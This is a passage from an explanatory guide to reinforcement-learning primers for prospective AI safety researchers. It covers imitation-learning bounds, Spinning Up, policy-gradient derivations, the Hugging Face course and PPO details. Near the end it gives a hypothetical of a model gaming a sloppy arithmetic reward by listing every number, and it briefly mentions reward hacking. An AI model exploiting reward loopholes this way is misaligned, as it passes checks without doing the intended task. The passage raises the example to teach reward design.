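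1. Train a policy on the expert's rollouts.
2. Run that policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything and repeat.

The policy now learns what to do after its own mistakes. With enough rounds, the bound becomes roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate on the situations the learner encounters and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If u is 1, the earlier figures give 100 × 0.01 = 1 instead of 100. If a mistake can't be undone, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout training, which is expensive when the expert is a person.

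Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is behaviour cloning. The demonstrations are written responses, each action is a token, and the model learns to predict the next token from the expert's text so far. When it writes a response, it continues from its own text, including any errors. University of Washington slides on RL for language models give this "distribution drift" as one reason to use RL, which trains on the model's own output. The slides credit the point to the second lecture of CS285.

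The T² bound may be too pessimistic here. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is also the usual loss for language models. This loss sums −log π(a | s) over all the expert's actions. A policy that always gets the first step wrong gives the expert's first action almost no probability, so its loss is very large, whereas a simple error count would record one mistake in 100.

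Their proof uses whole rollouts. Let ρ be the probability that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a rollout, and R the largest possible total reward. The learner's expected shortfall is at most R × ρ. If the learner has a 1% chance of departing at least once in 100 steps, and each step gives a reward of up to 1, it loses at most 100 × 0.01 = 1 on average. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, ρ is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, because the rollouts are identical up to the first disagreement. Low error on the expert's rollouts is therefore enough to protect the learner.

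With n demonstrations and a finite set of candidate policies Π, Foster and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall ≤ 8R log(2|Π| / δ) / n

The bound does not explicitly depend on the number of steps. If there is one reward at the end, a longer task does not necessarily require more demonstrations. If every step can earn a reward, R grows with the length of the task, so the bound does too, but linearly rather than quadratically. Under the same assumptions, DAgger cannot do better in general.

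Those assumptions are that the candidate policies include the expert's, that the learner uses the same weights at every step, and that the expert is deterministic. A language model meets the second. The third is doubtful, since people answer the same prompt in different ways. For an expert who varies, Foster and colleagues find that the worst-case shortfall still doesn't depend on length when the total reward is bounded, but it shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many. With rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow quadratically with length again. The first assumption is hard to check for human writers, and if it fails, DAgger may have advantages that the theorem doesn't cover.

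The experiments also support the theorem least in the setting closest to language models. On a simulated walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues varied the length from 50 to 500 steps and found little or no increase in the shortfall. They then trained a small GPT-2 model to close sequences of brackets in the right order by imitating an expert model of the same design, and the shortfall grew with length. They attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complicated policy, which is harder to learn from the same number of examples. The expert's weights also grew with length, which is consistent with this explanation, but weight size is only a rough proxy for difficulty. The bracket test therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but a long response can still be harder to imitate than a short one. Finding out whether a fine-tuned model drifts requires testing it on text it has written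 itself.

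## OpenAI's Spinning Up

Joshua Achiam wrote Spinning Up in Deep RL partly for people who wanted to work on AI safety, and it is more closely linked to the field than the other main primers. Its chapter on policy gradients is still good preparation for studying how RL changes a language model. Much of the rest is dated. Half of the algorithms suit only robots and similar control tasks, the reading list stops in 2019, and the installation instructions no longer match current software.

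### Where it came from

According to OpenAI's author page, Achiam was a research scientist on OpenAI's safety team and a doctoral student at Berkeley, where Pieter Abbeel advised him. OpenAI ran two training programmes, Scholars and Fellows, and found that people with little or no machine learning experience could quickly become practitioners with the right guidance. So many others were asking how to learn RL from scratch that the company decided to write down its informal advice. It released Spinning Up on 8 November 2018 and made it part of the curriculum for the 2019 Scholars and Fellows.

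In *Spinning Up Documentation* (2020), Achiam writes that one of the most common questions OpenAI received was "If I want to contribute to AI safety, how do I get started?" He answered that deep learning, and deep RL in particular, would be central to powerful AI. Safety methods would have to work with that technology, so people who wanted to develop them should study it. But deep RL was hard to get into because it had no standard textbook, papers left out implementation details, and the public code was hard to read without already knowing the algorithm.

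OpenAI held a one-day workshop on the material on 2 February 2019. It reported that more than 500 people applied, about 90 attended and nearly 300 more followed the livestream. In one of the recorded lectures, Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, spoke about how easily designers can reward behaviour they don't want, and about learning rewards from human preferences instead of writing them by hand. In the afternoon, participants worked on projects with researchers there to help. Many weren't sure what to work on or ran out of time. OpenAI had hoped workshops could provide mentoring on a large scale, and concluded that one day was too short for a suitable project.

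### What the learner gets

The primer opens with three chapters of theory, on vocabulary, kinds of algorithms and policy gradients. It then has an essay on becoming a researcher, a list of 105 papers and a few exercises. One problem set covers the basics of implementation and another ways that algorithms fail. The largest part is the code for six algorithms.

| Algorithm | Data | Main idea | Actions |
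|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) | On-policy | Make better-than-average actions more probable | From a list, or continuous |
| Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) | On-policy | The same, with a limit on how far each update moves the policy | From a list, or continuous |
| PPO | On-policy | A simpler way to discourage large moves | From a list, or continuous |
| Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) | Off-policy | Learn action values, and a policy that outputs the action they rate highest | Continuous only |
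| Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3) | Off-policy | DDPG with corrections for overestimated values | Continuous only |
| Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) | Off-policy | Learn action values, with a bonus for keeping the policy random | Continuous only |

Achiam chose the algorithms in Spinning Up to show two lines of development that end in PPO and SAC, which he considered close to the best policy-learning algorithms of the time for reliability and data efficiency. VPG, TRPO and PPO directly improve the policy's expected return. DDPG and its descendants can be unstable, because closely satisfying the Bellman equation doesn't guarantee a good policy.

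In the essay *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher* (2018), Achiam expects readers to know some probability and calculus, the common types of neural network, and enough of one deep-learning library to write a simple supervised-learning program. He advises them to write the core algorithms themselves, simplest first: VPG, DQN, an actor-critic method called A2C, PPO and DDPG. Most take 250 to 300 lines, and a bare version of VPG takes about 80. He recommends testing each one on a task that takes less than five minutes on an ordinary computer, because broken RL code usually runs without an error message but never learns.

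The rest of the essay gives advice on research, very little of which is specific to robots. Achiam suggests that beginners start by improving an existing method, because such projects can take a few months, while solving an unsolved benchmark can take more than a year. He wants researchers to tune the method they are comparing against as carefully as their own. After tuning, they should start new runs with several seeds and commit in advance to reporting the results, whatever they are. If a method has several new parts, they should remove or replace each in turn to see which ones help. A safety researcher comparing two ways of training a language model needs to take the same precautions.

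### Deriving the policy gradient

OpenAI's *Part 3* derives the formula behind VPG, and most of the reasoning carries over unchanged to language models. The policy is a network with weights θ. Its expected return J is the return R of every possible rollout τ, weighted by the rollout's probability:

J(θ) = Σ_τ P(τ | θ) R(τ)

The gradient, ∇J, tells the program how J would change if it nudged each weight. The program then takes a small step in the direction that raises J:

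θ ← θ + α ∇J(θ)

Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so the gradient is

∇J(θ) = Σ_τ ∇P(τ | θ) R(τ)

No program can go through every possible rollout. It can only run the policy and average over the rollouts it gets, and this sum is not yet an average because the probabilities no longer appear in it as weights. The *log-derivative trick* puts them back. The derivative of log x is 1/x, so ∇log P = ∇P / P, and therefore ∇P = P ∇log P. Substituting this gives

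∇J(θ) = Σ_τ P(τ | θ) ∇log P(τ | θ) R(τ) = E[∇log P(τ | θ) R(τ)]

where E stands for the average over rollouts from the current policy.

The next step removes the environment. Taking the logarithm turns the product that gives a rollout's probability into a sum:

log P(τ | θ) = log P(s₀) + Σ_t [log P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) + log π(a_t | s_t)]

Changing the policy's weights does not change how the environment works, so the gradients of the first two kinds of term are zero. Only the policy's own terms remain:

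∇J(θ) = E[Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t) R(τ)]

The program can therefore learn without knowing the rules of the game. It also needs only the value of the return, not its derivative, so the return can come from a game, a person, a reward model or a set of software tests. *Policy Gradients*, a set of notes on Stanford's CS224R, likewise warns programmers not to differentiate through the sampled actions and rewards.

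This formula has an obvious flaw. Suppose a robot picks up a coin worth 5 on its first move and falls into a hole on its second, for a reward of −1. The return is 4, so the update makes both moves more probable, including the fall. Rewards that came before an action can't be a consequence of it, and the program can leave them out. It weights each action only by the *reward-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from that action on:

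∇J(θ) = E[Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t) R̂_t], where R̂_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + …

The coin now gets a weight of 4 and the fall a weight of −1.

Dropping the earlier rewards doesn't change the average gradient. In any situation, the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of that sum is zero. Applying the log-derivative trick to the sum gives

E[∇log π(a | s)] = 0

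Achiam calls this the Expected Grad-Log-Prob lemma, since he knew of no standard name for it. The expression still averages zero when multiplied by a number that was fixed before the program chose the action. Earlier rewards are such numbers, so they only add noise to the estimate. Dropping them makes no difference for a language model whose only reward arrives at the end of the response, because every token has the same reward-to-go.

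The lemma also allows the program to subtract a *baseline* b(s), which may be any function of the situation:

∇J(θ) = E[Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t) (R̂_t − b(s_t))]

The usual baseline is the value function V(s), and subtracting it from the reward-to-go gives an estimate of the advantage. The program trains a critic alongside the policy to estimate V(s), reducing the squared error between the critic's prediction and the reward-to-go. According to the Stanford notes, a learned value baseline only approximates the one that would reduce noise the most. Spinning Up's on-policy programs use a more elaborate advantage estimate built from the critic's TD errors, and Achiam strongly advises readers to study it.

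### A policy with two actions

A policy that chooses between two actions, A and B, shows what the baseline does. Each action has a score that starts at 0, so softmax gives each action a probability of 0.5. Action A always earns a reward of 1, and B always earns 0. The learning rate α is 1.

The scores change as in Sutton and Barto's gradient bandit, so the gradient of log π is +0.5 for the chosen action's score and −0.5 for the other. If the program samples A, the reward of 1 multiplies both:

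- score of A: 0 + 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5
- score of B: 0 − 1 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.5

The probability of A rises to 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If the program samples B instead, which happens half the time, the reward is 0 and the probabilities stay the same.

Now let the program subtract a baseline of 0.5, which is the policy's average reward. Sampling B gives a weight of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5:

- score of B: 0 + 1 × (−0.5) × 0.5 = −0.25
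- score of A: 0 − 1 × (−0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25

The probability of A rises to about 0.62, although the program never tried A. Sampling A gives a weight of +0.5 and the same new scores. Without the baseline, the score of A rises by 0.5 half the time and by 0 the other half, which averages 0.25. With the baseline, it rises by 0.25 every time, so the update no longer depends on which action the program samples. Most problems are more complicated, so a baseline usually reduces the noise without removing it.

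The baseline matters much more if we add 10 to both rewards. A now earns 11 and B earns 10, so A is better by the same amount as before. But if the program samples B first without a baseline, the weight of 10 raises B's score to 5 and lowers A's to −5. The probability of B jumps above 99.99%, and the program will hardly ever try A again. A baseline of 10.5 gives the same small update towards A as in the original problem.

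Programs usually carry out this update by defining a loss, −log π(a | s) × weight, and letting the deep-learning library reduce it. OpenAI warns that in policy gradients this loss "means nothing", although people who come from supervised learning expect a falling loss to mean progress. Its gradient is correct only at the current weights, with data from the current policy. After one step, the loss is no longer connected to performance, so the number to watch is the average return. Suppose action A is better on average but its rewards vary, and one unlucky sample of A earns 0. With a baseline of 0.5, the loss for that sample is 0.5 × log π(A). A program that kept stepping on this one sample could push the loss down without limit by making A less and less likely. PPO's clipped objective is one way to reuse a batch for several steps with less danger of this.

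### Short programs and what they leave out

OpenAI's example program for the first version of the policy gradient formula is 128 lines long. Changing it to reward-to-go requires adding one function and changing two other lines, so a learner can see which line of code corresponds to which line of the derivation. Achiam gave the six full algorithms the same structure, but they share almost no code except for logging, saving and running on several processors. Readers can therefore study one file without searching through a library, and once they understand one algorithm they can compare it with the next almost line by line.

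To keep the programs short, Achiam removed tricks that other implementations use. For instance, none of the six rescales its observations to a standard range, and SAC lacks some regularization terms from its original code. He also made DDPG, TD3 and SAC update at the same fixed intervals, which other public versions don't. As a result, the programs perform roughly as intended but do not match the best published results on every task, and Achiam advises caution about using them in scientific comparisons.

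The most noticeable omission from the package is a deep Q-network (DQN) program. Achiam's essay puts DQN second in the order of algorithms to write, and the 2019 workshop had a session on writing one together, but learners have no version in the package to check theirs against. Users asked for one when OpenAI reviewed the primer in April 2019. The package's networks are also small and take a plain list of numbers as input, so the programs can't learn Atari from the screen or handle text without major changes.

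### Installing it now

Users in the same review asked for alternatives to TensorFlow 1, which the original code used. In January 2020, OpenAI released PyTorch versions of every algorithm except TRPO, then put Spinning Up into maintenance mode. It promised to fix serious bugs, and planned to add more open-source environments and algorithms if it ever made another major update.

Spinning Up depends on outdated software. Achiam's instructions call for Python 3.6 because, according to an older version of OpenAI's installation page, TensorFlow did not work on Python 3.7 in November 2018. TensorFlow 1 never became available for Python 3.8 or later, and Python 3.6 stopped receiving security fixes in 2021. A beginner who tries to install the full package on a current version of Python is therefore likely to fail before running anything.

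A second problem is that the example code doesn't work with current versions of Gym, the library that supplies the practice tasks. The code expects four values after each step, but since 2022 Gym and its maintained successor, Gymnasium, have returned five, because they distinguish between a task that has ended and one that has run out of time. They also return two values instead of one at the start of each episode, so the old code stops with an error almost at once. The official installation test, which trains PPO for about ten minutes on a lunar lander, also names a version of the task that Gymnasium has replaced.

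The simulated robots in many of the examples need a physics engine called MuJoCo. In 2020 it required a licence, with a free trial of 30 days, or a year for students. It is now free, but Spinning Up connects to it through an older package that its developers no longer maintain.

For most learners, the simplest solution is not to install Spinning Up. The 128-line PyTorch example runs on its own once the learner replaces Gym with Gymnasium and updates the few lines that call it. The theory chapters and the essay need no installation.

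### The safety rationale since 2018

Achiam's prediction that deep RL would be central to powerful AI has held up well, and so has his choice of policy gradients. Wolfe's *Policy Gradients*, an introduction to the underlying mathematics, describes PPO as heavily used for RLHF. The GRPO updates common in work on reasoning models use the same derivation, with the average score of a group of responses as the baseline. Someone who has worked through *Part 3* can read GRPO code and understand why it subtracts that average.

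The other half of the package has turned out to be less useful for safety work on language models. Spinning Up's versions of DDPG, TD3 and SAC output only continuous actions, so they can't choose tokens. Every program in Spinning Up also takes the environment's reward as given, so a learner never trains a reward model or examines whether the reward measures what the designer wanted, even though Amodei talked about this at the workshop. The introduction told readers they could make a difference to AI safety by becoming expert in the material. That was optimistic even in 2018, and today the material covers only the optimisation part of the problem.

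The safety section of OpenAI's *Key Papers in Deep RL* reflects what Achiam and many of his colleagues worked on. It lists six papers, all from 2016 to 2018. One surveys safety problems in general. Another, by Christiano and colleagues, describes learning rewards from human preferences and is an ancestor of RLHF. The other four are about avoiding damage while an agent learns, for example by letting a person block dangerous actions or by teaching a robot to undo what it has done.

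One of those four is Achiam's own paper on Constrained Policy Optimization, a method for earning reward while keeping a separate measure of harm below a limit. His thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), reports that on a broader set of tasks this method was less reliable than simpler ones that adjust a penalty for harm during training, which contradicted his earlier experiments. The list does not include this later result, so its coverage of the method is out of date.

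Spinning Up's larger omissions are RLHF for language models, policies that exploit errors in a reward model, and reward hacking by models trained on verifiable rewards. Its age explains most of the gaps, but it also omits Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 work on interruptible agents, which predates it. The section on reproducibility, which lists seven papers on how RL experiments mislead researchers, is less dated than the section on safety.

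## The Hugging Face course

With Hugging Face's free course, a learner who can't install Spinning Up can train a first agent in a web browser in one afternoon. In Spinning Up, Achiam recommends that beginners start by writing the algorithms themselves, whereas the Hugging Face course has them run a finished PPO program in the first unit and write their own in the last. Learners start quickly this way, but the exercises that matter most for language models are the two in which they write a policy-gradient algorithm and then PPO.

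### Units, libraries and certificate

Thomas Simonini, whom Practical AI's *Exploring deep reinforcement learning* introduces as a developer advocate at Hugging Face, created the course with Omar Sanseviero. Each unit comes with reading, and nearly all have a practical exercise, usually in a notebook, which is a web page that mixes explanations with code the learner can run. The free version of Google Colab, a service that runs notebooks on Google's computers, is enough for most of them, according to *A free course from beginner to expert*, the syllabus page. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* lists the units in this order:

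| Unit | What the learner trains | Source of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | Lunar lander | Stable-Baselines3 (PPO) |
| Bonus 1. Huggy | A dog that fetches a stick | Unity ML-Agents |
| 2. Q-learning | A walker on a frozen lake; a taxi | The learner writes it |
| 3. Deep Q-learning | Space Invaders | RL Baselines3 Zoo (DQN) |
| Bonus 2. Automatic tuning | Better settings for an algorithm | Optuna |
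| 4. Policy gradients | A cart that balances a pole; a helicopter game | The learner writes it |
| 5. Unity ML-Agents | A bear that throws snowballs; an agent that topples a pyramid | Unity ML-Agents |
| 6. Actor-critic | A robot arm | Stable-Baselines3 (A2C) |
| 7. Several agents | A two-player football team | Unity ML-Agents |
| 8, part 1. PPO | Lunar lander | The learner writes it, using CleanRL as a reference |
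| 8, part 2. PPO with Doom | A player for a simple level of Doom | Sample Factory |
| Bonus 3. Advanced topics | Nothing | None |
| Bonus 5. Imitation learning | A robot in a video game | Godot RL Agents |

Stable-Baselines3 is a library of standard RL algorithms written in PyTorch. RL Baselines3 Zoo adds scripts for training, tuning and recording videos. Sample Factory trains quickly by running many copies of a game at once. CleanRL, much like Spinning Up, puts each algorithm in a single file so people can read it from top to bottom.

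Learners upload their trained agents to the Hub, Hugging Face's site for sharing models, and pass an assignment if the agent reaches a minimum score. According to Hugging Face's *The certification process*, learners earn a certificate of completion for passing 80% of the assignments and a certificate of excellence for passing all of them, with no fee or deadline. The certificate is weak evidence of understanding, because only the agent's score counts and the first notebook gives the solution after each blank.

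### The first lander, step by step

In Hugging Face's *Train your first Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent*, the lander's observation is eight numbers: its horizontal and vertical position, its speed in both directions, its angle, how fast it is turning, and whether each leg is touching the ground. Its four actions are firing the left, right or main engine and doing nothing. The reward rises as the lander gets closer to the pad, slows down and stays level. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, and each frame of firing subtracts 0.3 for the main engine or 0.03 for a side engine. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100.

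The exercise has five steps:

1. Create the environment. The notebook runs 16 copies of it at once, which gives more varied experience.
2. Create the PPO agent. The learner selects "MlpPolicy", an ordinary network for lists of numbers, and the solution adds some settings to speed up training.
3. Train for a million steps, which takes about 20 minutes. The copies share the total, so each runs for 62,500 steps.
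4. Evaluate the agent on ten landings in a separate environment. The program now takes the policy's most probable action every time instead of drawing one at random.
5. Upload the agent. A single function evaluates it again, records a video, writes a description and publishes everything on the Hub.

In Hugging Face's own run, the agent scored 200.20 on average, with a standard deviation of 20.80, and Hugging Face describes it in the notebook as ready to land on the Moon. But the pass mark is 200 for the average minus the standard deviation, and this agent gets only 179.40. A learner who copies the solution exactly may therefore fail the assignment and need to train the agent for longer or change the settings.

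Ten landings are also a small sample. With that much variation, the average has a standard error of about 6.6 points, so a second evaluation of the same agent could easily come out several points higher or lower. A learner who keeps evaluating until the agent passes is selecting a lucky score. Achiam tries to prevent this habit by telling researchers to use new seeds and report every result.

The course's glossary wrongly defines off-policy algorithms as those that use a different policy in training and at "inference time". By that definition, the PPO agent in step 4 would be off-policy, since it samples its actions from its policy in training and takes the most probable action in the test. PPO is on-policy because the term depends only on which policy produced the training data. The mistake could confuse people who go on to language models, where "inference" usually means running the finished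 model.

### What Stable-Baselines3 decides for the learner

Learners can finish the first unit without knowing about the following choices, which are built into the library. A later section explains how a PPO program implements them.

| Choice | What Stable-Baselines3 does by default | What the learner may be unable to diagnose |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage estimation | Adds up TD errors, giving later ones less weight | Whether poor updates come from a bad critic or from noisy returns |
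| Normalization | Rescales advantages within each small batch, but leaves rewards and lists of numbers alone | Why a new task with observations in the thousands trains badly |
| Network initialization | Keeps the policy's last layer small, so all actions start out about equally likely | Why a home-made policy favours one action from the start |
| Time limits | Adds the critic's estimate of the missing rewards when time runs out | Why the critic undervalues situations that often occur near the time limit |

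Such a choice can cause trouble later, as with time limits. The lander task stops after 1,000 steps. If the lander is still descending then, and the critic's estimate of the remaining reward is 120 points, Stable-Baselines3 with gamma at 0.99 adds 118.8 (0.99 × 120) to the last reward, so the agent learns as if the flight had continued.

If the learner builds a new task and reports the time limit as a real ending, like a crash, the library adds no estimate of future reward, and the critic learns that no reward follows. The lander's eight observations don't include a clock, so the critic can't distinguish this moment from an identical one with plenty of time left, and it will undervalue both. The program runs without an error message. The notebook explains Gymnasium's two signals, "terminated" and "truncated", but a learner who only calls the library never sees how the difference affects training.

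The notebook's description of PPO is also slightly wrong. Hugging Face tells learners that PPO learns an action-value function, which would be Q(s, a), but the critic in Stable-Baselines3 estimates V(s). Someone who looks in the code for a separate value for each engine won't find one.

### Whether to start with a library

The main argument for starting with a library is speed. When the course launched, KDnuggets estimated that the first unit would take about two hours of theory and one hour of practice. Someone unsure about RL can find out in an afternoon whether they enjoy it, while someone who starts with Sutton and Barto may read for weeks before training anything.

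Using a library also lets learners focus more on the environment and the reward, which matter more to many safety researchers than the details of an optimiser. The penalty for running the lander's main engine for 334 frames is slightly larger than the penalty for a crash, so a learner might wonder whether an agent would ever do better to crash early than to descend slowly. They could test this by raising the fuel penalty and training again for 20 minutes. This test isn't part of the exercise, whose extra challenges include longer training and other tasks, such as driving a car.

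Unit 5 comes closer to reward design. The agent, a bear, gets one point for every target it hits with a snowball. To stop it throwing at every step, the designers changed the environment rather than the reward, making the bear wait half a second between throws. The text also advises against complicated rewards because they might rule out interesting strategies. That is reasonable advice for a game, but a safety researcher also has to ask whether an unexpected strategy does what the designer wanted.

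However, a learner who has only called a library has little basis for working out why training failed. The fault could be in the environment, the reward, the settings or the algorithm, and they have practised changing only some of these. They also can't easily modify the algorithm, as much research requires. *drl zh*, another free course, avoids the problem by having learners write DQN, SAC and PPO from scratch.

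Simonini and Sanseviero partly answer the objection with three exercises learners write themselves. In Unit 2, learners fill a table of action values for a lake with 16 states and a taxi game with 500. In Unit 4, they write Reinforce, the basic policy-gradient method, in PyTorch. An optional page gives much the same derivation as Spinning Up. In *deep rl class with huggingface*, one learner reports a perfect 500 with no variation on the pole-balancing task after 10,000 episodes, but very uneven results on the helicopter game. Both results are useful to a beginner, and the second shows how noisy the method can be before Unit 6 explains how a critic reduces the noise.

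In Unit 8, learners return to the lunar lander with their own PPO implementation. In *hugging face deep rl course*, a graduate describes using CleanRL as a reference and solving the lander in a run of two million steps. Learners who kept their Unit 1 agent can compare the two programs on the same task, which is a good way to find out what the library was doing. For DQN, learners only run a plain version through RL Baselines3 Zoo in Unit 3, and Hugging Face refers those who want to write it themselves to CleanRL.

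So the objection to starting with a library applies mostly to people who stop early. A learner short of time could do Units 1 and 4, the theory in Unit 6 and the first part of Unit 8. This skips the game engines but keeps nearly everything that leads to language models.

### What no longer works

Under the low-maintenance notice, learners can't enter their Unit 7 football team in matches against other people's teams, but Hugging Face says they can still train it and watch it play. Unit 1 still sends learners to the leaderboard to find their result. The leaderboard no longer works, but they can calculate the result by subtracting the standard deviation of their reward from the average reward.

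The latest change to the course's repository listed by Ecosyste.ms dates from 17 April 2025, though its data end in May 2025 and there may have been later changes. The data show 73 open issues. In Hugging Face's *Issues*, users reported in May 2024 that an outdated dependency would no longer install and that a configuration file for Huggy was missing. One reader also asked about a missing summation sign in the policy-gradient formula, which could confuse someone new to the mathematics. Ecosyste.ms' *huggingface/deep-rl-class issues and pull requests* shows that a proposed fix for the Doom exercise's dependencies was still waiting in autumn 2024.

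The libraries have also changed. The first notebook installs a preview of Stable-Baselines3 2.0, while *Stable Baselines3 Documentation* (2026) covers release 2.9.0, from June 2026. Stable-Baselines3 now uses "LunarLander-v3" in its examples, so learners who install current versions should replace "v2" with "v3" in the course's code. At least one person has done this successfully. FreudArthur shared an agent, *PPO Agent playing LunarLander-v3*, in a repository called "RL-Course", and it was on the Hub in August 2026.

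Getting the certificate may be harder. In *Error Generating Deep RL Course Certificate*, a Hugging Face forum thread last active on 30 June 2026, a learner gets an error instead of a certificate. Another user ran a copy of the certificate program and found that the learner had passed about 81.8% of the assignments, enough to qualify. The copy failed only when adding the name to Hugging Face's official list, and it produced the certificate once the user skipped that step. The user couldn't access the official program, so the diagnosis is uncertain. Anyone who needs proof of the work can link to their agents on the Hub.

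### From Stable-Baselines3 to TRL

The course briefly introduces RLHF on a page in Bonus Unit 3, which Hugging Face presents as a set of resources for further study. The page has no notebook, so learners don't train a reward model or a language model. After finishing every assignment, the graduate who solved the lander with his own PPO implementation listed building an RLHF system among the things to explore next.

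Hugging Face's library for training language models with reinforcement learning is TRL, short for Transformer Reinforcement Learning. Its code looks familiar after Stable-Baselines3, where the user passes a policy and an environment to PPO and calls `learn`. To use GRPO in TRL, the user passes a language model, a set of prompts and a reward function to a trainer and calls `train`. Several habits carry over, such as evaluating on separate data, watching the average reward and changing one setting at a time. Understanding how PPO limits policy changes also helps, since GRPO uses a similar limit.

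Much of the rest is new. In ordinary single-response training, the user has to set how many responses the model writes to each prompt, how long they may be and how strong the KL penalty is, but doesn't have to create a simulator or choose from a list of engines. The maximum length acts as a time limit. A response that reaches it stops mid-sentence, and the user has to decide whether the model should learn from that response.

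A run's computing needs also change. The lander's default policy and critic have about 10,000 weights between them, so simulating the flights takes much of the time. The course instructions include switching on a graphics processor, but current versions of Stable-Baselines3 print a warning against using one for PPO with networks this small. A small language model has hundreds of millions of weights, and fitting it into a graphics processor's memory is often the first obstacle. Hugging Face's separate language-model courses are a better place to learn how to do this than Stable-Baselines3.

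The biggest gap in the learner's practice is reward design. The lander comes with a reward, while a TRL user usually has to choose or write one. If the user gives one point whenever the correct number appears anywhere in the response to an arithmetic problem, a model could earn the point by listing every number from 1 to 100. The lander exercise doesn't prepare learners to look for such loopholes, but they could start practising in Unit 1 by rewriting the lander's reward and watching what the agent does.

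## Writing PPO from scratch

After the basic policy gradient, learners most often write PPO in full, and Hugging Face and Achiam both assign it to beginners. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues presented it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) as a simpler alternative to TRPO that requires changing only a few lines of an ordinary policy-gradient program. It has since become one of the most popular on-policy algorithms, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), so learners can check their programs against many published scores. People entering AI safety also have reason to learn PPO because RLHF has relied on it.

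The central formula fits on one line, and most of the difficulty is in the code around it.

### CleanRL's single files

CleanRL, the reference for Hugging Face's PPO exercise, puts each variant of an algorithm in its own complete file. PPO has separate files for simple control tasks, Atari games and robots, with most of the code duplicated across them. In *CleanRL*, Huang, Dossa and colleagues (2021) count 337 lines in the Atari version. They estimate that reading PPO in a modular library requires understanding 7 to 15 files, which can contain thousands of lines.

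The repetition is useful for learning because someone can compare the basic file with the Atari file and see the changes Atari requires, which come to about 30 lines. Most variables are also global, so a learner can interrupt a run and inspect them. But a programmer who fixes a bug in one file has to fix it again in the others. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists other libraries with the same design, including CORL for offline RL.

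Spinning Up's programs are short too, but Achiam left out tricks that other implementations use. By contrast, *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Huang et al., 2022), a post on the ICLR Blog Track, lists 37 details that Huang and colleagues had to match when they rebuilt OpenAI's PPO code in PyTorch, with a link to the relevant line of OpenAI's code for each. The post and its video tutorials are probably the best guide for someone writing PPO for the first time.

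### Collecting a batch

The program starts N copies of the environment and runs the policy in each for M steps. OpenAI's usual Atari settings are 8 copies and 128 steps, which gives a batch of 1,024 steps. For each step the program stores the observation, the action, the log-probability of that action, the reward, the critic's estimate and a flag for whether the game has ended. A copy that finishes its game starts a new one immediately, so a segment of 128 steps can begin partway through one game and end partway through the next.

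Huang and colleagues say a common mistake is to play one whole episode at a time and then learn from it. This is slow because the network handles one observation per pass instead of eight. It also takes a lot of memory in long games, since an Atari episode can last 100,000 steps. With fixed segments, the program learns from steps 1 to 128, then continues the same game from step 129. It uses the critic's estimate for the next situation in place of the rewards that come after the segment.

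### Generalized advantage estimation

The program now needs an advantage for every step in the batch. It first computes the TD errors:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, add these up with shrinking weights:

Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) has a parameter λ, between 0 and 1, that sets how much weight later TD errors get. In code, the advantages are easiest to compute backwards from the last step, because each one equals that step's TD error plus γλ times the next step's advantage.

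The corridor takes three moves and has a reward of 10 at the exit. With a gamma of 0.9, the true values of the three cells are 8.1, 9 and 10, but an inaccurate critic estimates them at 5, 6 and 8.

| Move | Reward | Estimate before | Estimate after | TD error | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0.4 | 2.89 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 1.2 | 2.91 | 3.0 |
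| 3 | 10 | 8 | 0 (game over) | 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.0 |

With λ at 0.95, γλ is 0.855. The last advantage is 2, the one before it is 1.2 + 0.855 × 2 = 2.91, and the first is 0.4 + 0.855 × 2.91 = 2.89.

With λ at 0, each advantage is just the TD error. The first move then gets only 0.4, because the program relies on the critic's low estimate for the second cell. With λ at 1, it gets the actual return minus the critic's estimate, 8.1 − 5 = 3.1. This is correct on average however bad the critic is, but in a game of chance it also includes the luck of every later move. Raising λ therefore reduces error from the critic but adds noise from the game. Lowering gamma also reduces noise, but Schulman and colleagues point out that a gamma below 1 biases the result even with a perfect critic, while a λ below 1 does so only if the critic is wrong.

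If the segment ends after the second move, the calculation doesn't include the reward of 10. The second move's advantage is then 1.2, and the first move's is 0.4 + 0.855 × 1.2 = 1.43.

The end-of-game flag is a frequent source of bugs at this point. If the program ignores it and treats the first cell of the next game as the situation after move 3, the last TD error becomes 10 + 0.9 × 5 − 8 = 6.5 instead of 2, and the mistake spreads back to the earlier moves.

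### Minibatches and the clip

The program shuffles the 1,024 steps, splits them into four minibatches of 256 and updates the weights once on each. It makes four passes like this, reshuffling each time, so every batch of experience produces 16 updates.

Huang and colleagues describe a second common mistake, drawing each minibatch at random from the whole batch. Four independent draws of 256 leave out about 32% of the steps in any one pass (0.75⁴) and use some others more than once. Shuffling the batch once and splitting it into four uses every step exactly once.

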